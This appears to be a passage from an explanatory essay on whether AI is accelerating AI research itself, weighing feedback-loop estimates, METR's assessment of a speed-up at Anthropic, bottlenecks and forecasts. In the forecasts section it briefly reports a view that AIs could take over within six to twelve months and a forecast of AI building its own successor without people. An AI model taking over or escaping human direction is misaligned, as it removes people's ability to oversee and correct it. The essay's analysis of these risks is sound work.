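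Another way to estimate ε_RC gives a lower result. It assumes that a company can make up for a less capable model by running more copies of it. Estimates from 2023 imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If running AI accounts for half of research spending, a point then raises research effort by about 7 to 15 per cent. Even at 30 per cent, the loop would reach the threshold only if companies spent at least half their research budgets on running AI. Companies don't publish that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. However, the 2023 estimates predate coding agents, and there may be research that no number of copies of a weaker model can do.

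The calibration also leaves out loops that would add to the total. AI can find cheaper ways to run AI, which lets a company run more copies. METR's expenditure horizons suggest that this loop is weak for now, since agents soon stopped finding improvements however much they spent. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. This second loop can run into obstacles outside research. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

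### Accelerations that stop, or stay narrow

A feedback strength above 1 today can fall below 1 by next year. Suppose that training a model involves two kinds of calculation, one using 90 per cent of the computing power and the other 10 per cent, and AI can improve only the larger one. At first, a 1 per cent improvement there raises overall efficiency by 0.9 per cent. Once that calculation has become nine times as efficient, both use the same amount of computing power, and a further 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.5 per cent. If the other steps in the loop multiply to 1.5, the loop's strength has fallen from 1.35 to 0.75.

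Overall efficiency has risen fivefold by then, and it cannot rise more than tenfold unless somebody improves the other calculation. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a method gets close to its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new designs for models.

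An acceleration could also continue but remain narrow, because many abilities that matter to the rest of the economy play no part in the loop. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in twelve months, then six, then three, but each doubling adds half as much to those broader abilities as the one before. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster, while the broader abilities would improve at a constant rate.

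*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every field would follow soon after AI automates AI research. An AI can practise programming and mathematics inside a data centre because a computer can mark the answers, but it can't practise running a hospital there. Naam likewise expects AI to become superhuman in fields with reliable checks, as it already has in chess and Go, but not in every field.

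The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is now good at, because both reward enormous persistence in collecting easy results. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours in 2026. If he is right about the resemblance, narrow abilities may be enough to drive the loop. The gains would not necessarily spread to other work, though Cunningham and colleagues note that they might, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

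### The pace of 2026

In September 2026 Naam saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, and estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The calibration gives a similar result if the fourfold uplift applies to only a third of research, since the loop's strength is then 0.19, about a fifth of what is needed.

Naam relied partly on OpenAI's figures for its own research. The company's models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was not greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Based on the ECI rule of thumb, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to achieve the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, though he concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. The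 figures are good evidence that AI was far from running a laboratory by itself, but AI that often needs help can still make its users much faster.

Publicly available models also showed little acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that anyone looking only at released models could see a constant pace apart from a single jump at Mythos. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic was based partly on scores for the company's unreleased models.

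The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Staff using the most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, though this came from informal polls and interviews.

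Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Opus 5.5. In early November it wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic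 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### Why a doubled pace can fit either answer

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on methods and training compute. If the two contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both thinking and experiments. If those also count equally, the thinking has to go nine times as fast, since nine is the square of three. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps 10, close to the 12 that staff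 reported.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the squaring depends on the equal weights. With a weight of one-third for thinking, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, a threefold gain in methods would take 27 times as much thinking.

An uplift of 12 almost exactly matches what the calibration required for a 16-point difference in scores. But the newest internal model probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the difference were 24 points, the feedback strength would be about 0.67, and lower still after allowing for the part of research that isn't human work. Uplift may have risen more per point in the latest step than it did on average. It doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest model, which would put the loop above the threshold if the models were less than 4.5 points apart, or less than about 2.3 points apart if staff work accounts for half of research.

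The doubled pace isn't enough to show that the loop is above the threshold for sustained acceleration, because a loop below it also speeds up progress. Suppose people and new computers produce improvements at a rate of 1, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. Those improvements lead to a further 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2, so progress levels off at twice its original pace. After three rounds the pace is already 1.88, close to METR's estimate. With a strength of 0.9, the pace reaches 1.9 after one round and 3.4 after three. With a strength above 1, it never levels off. METR's estimate is compatible with all of these strengths, depending on how many rounds have taken place since AI began to help. Another year of measurements would make them much easier to tell apart, provided that other inputs kept growing at their old rates.

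### Forecasts

Forecasters had mostly expected less acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with better methods, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave an 8 per cent chance. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was well above that range, although its widest range extended down to 1.3.

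Other forecasts concern autonomy. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. Such a system could exist even if the feedback were too weak to sustain acceleration.

METR's findings led many people to expect faster progress. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the expected case. All of these forecasts assume that the feedback loop will keep getting stronger, or at least that progress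 will keep accelerating, and the evidence for this is about one year of data from one company.

In an analysis described by Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but, as the figures for chips showed, doesn't rule one out.

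### What Hanson and Yudkowsky would have expected

Neither man made a numerical forecast for AI that does part of the research under human direction. Hanson's 2008 view implies that such AI would be another useful tool, that companies using it would speed up somewhat, and that competitors would soon have similar tools. If METR's estimate is right, one company's pace nearly doubled within about a year, which is more than this view would suggest. But the gain came from AI assisting a large staff, which fits Hanson's picture of research better than a single machine rewriting itself would.

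Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise over weeks or hours once an AI could usefully redesign itself. Nothing that fast has happened, but by his account it shouldn't have yet, because people still direct the work. A near doubling of the pace is closer to what he expected from drugs that raise IQ.

They would disagree more about what comes next. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that the pace will keep rising as AI takes over the remaining human work, and that the leading company will pull away from the others. Hanson's predicts that bottlenecks will appear and competitors will stay close. METR studied only Anthropic, so its results don't show whether Anthropic is pulling away. At least one competitor may be accelerating too. According to the blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already speeding up his company's training and releases,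 and that he expected more acceleration over the next year.
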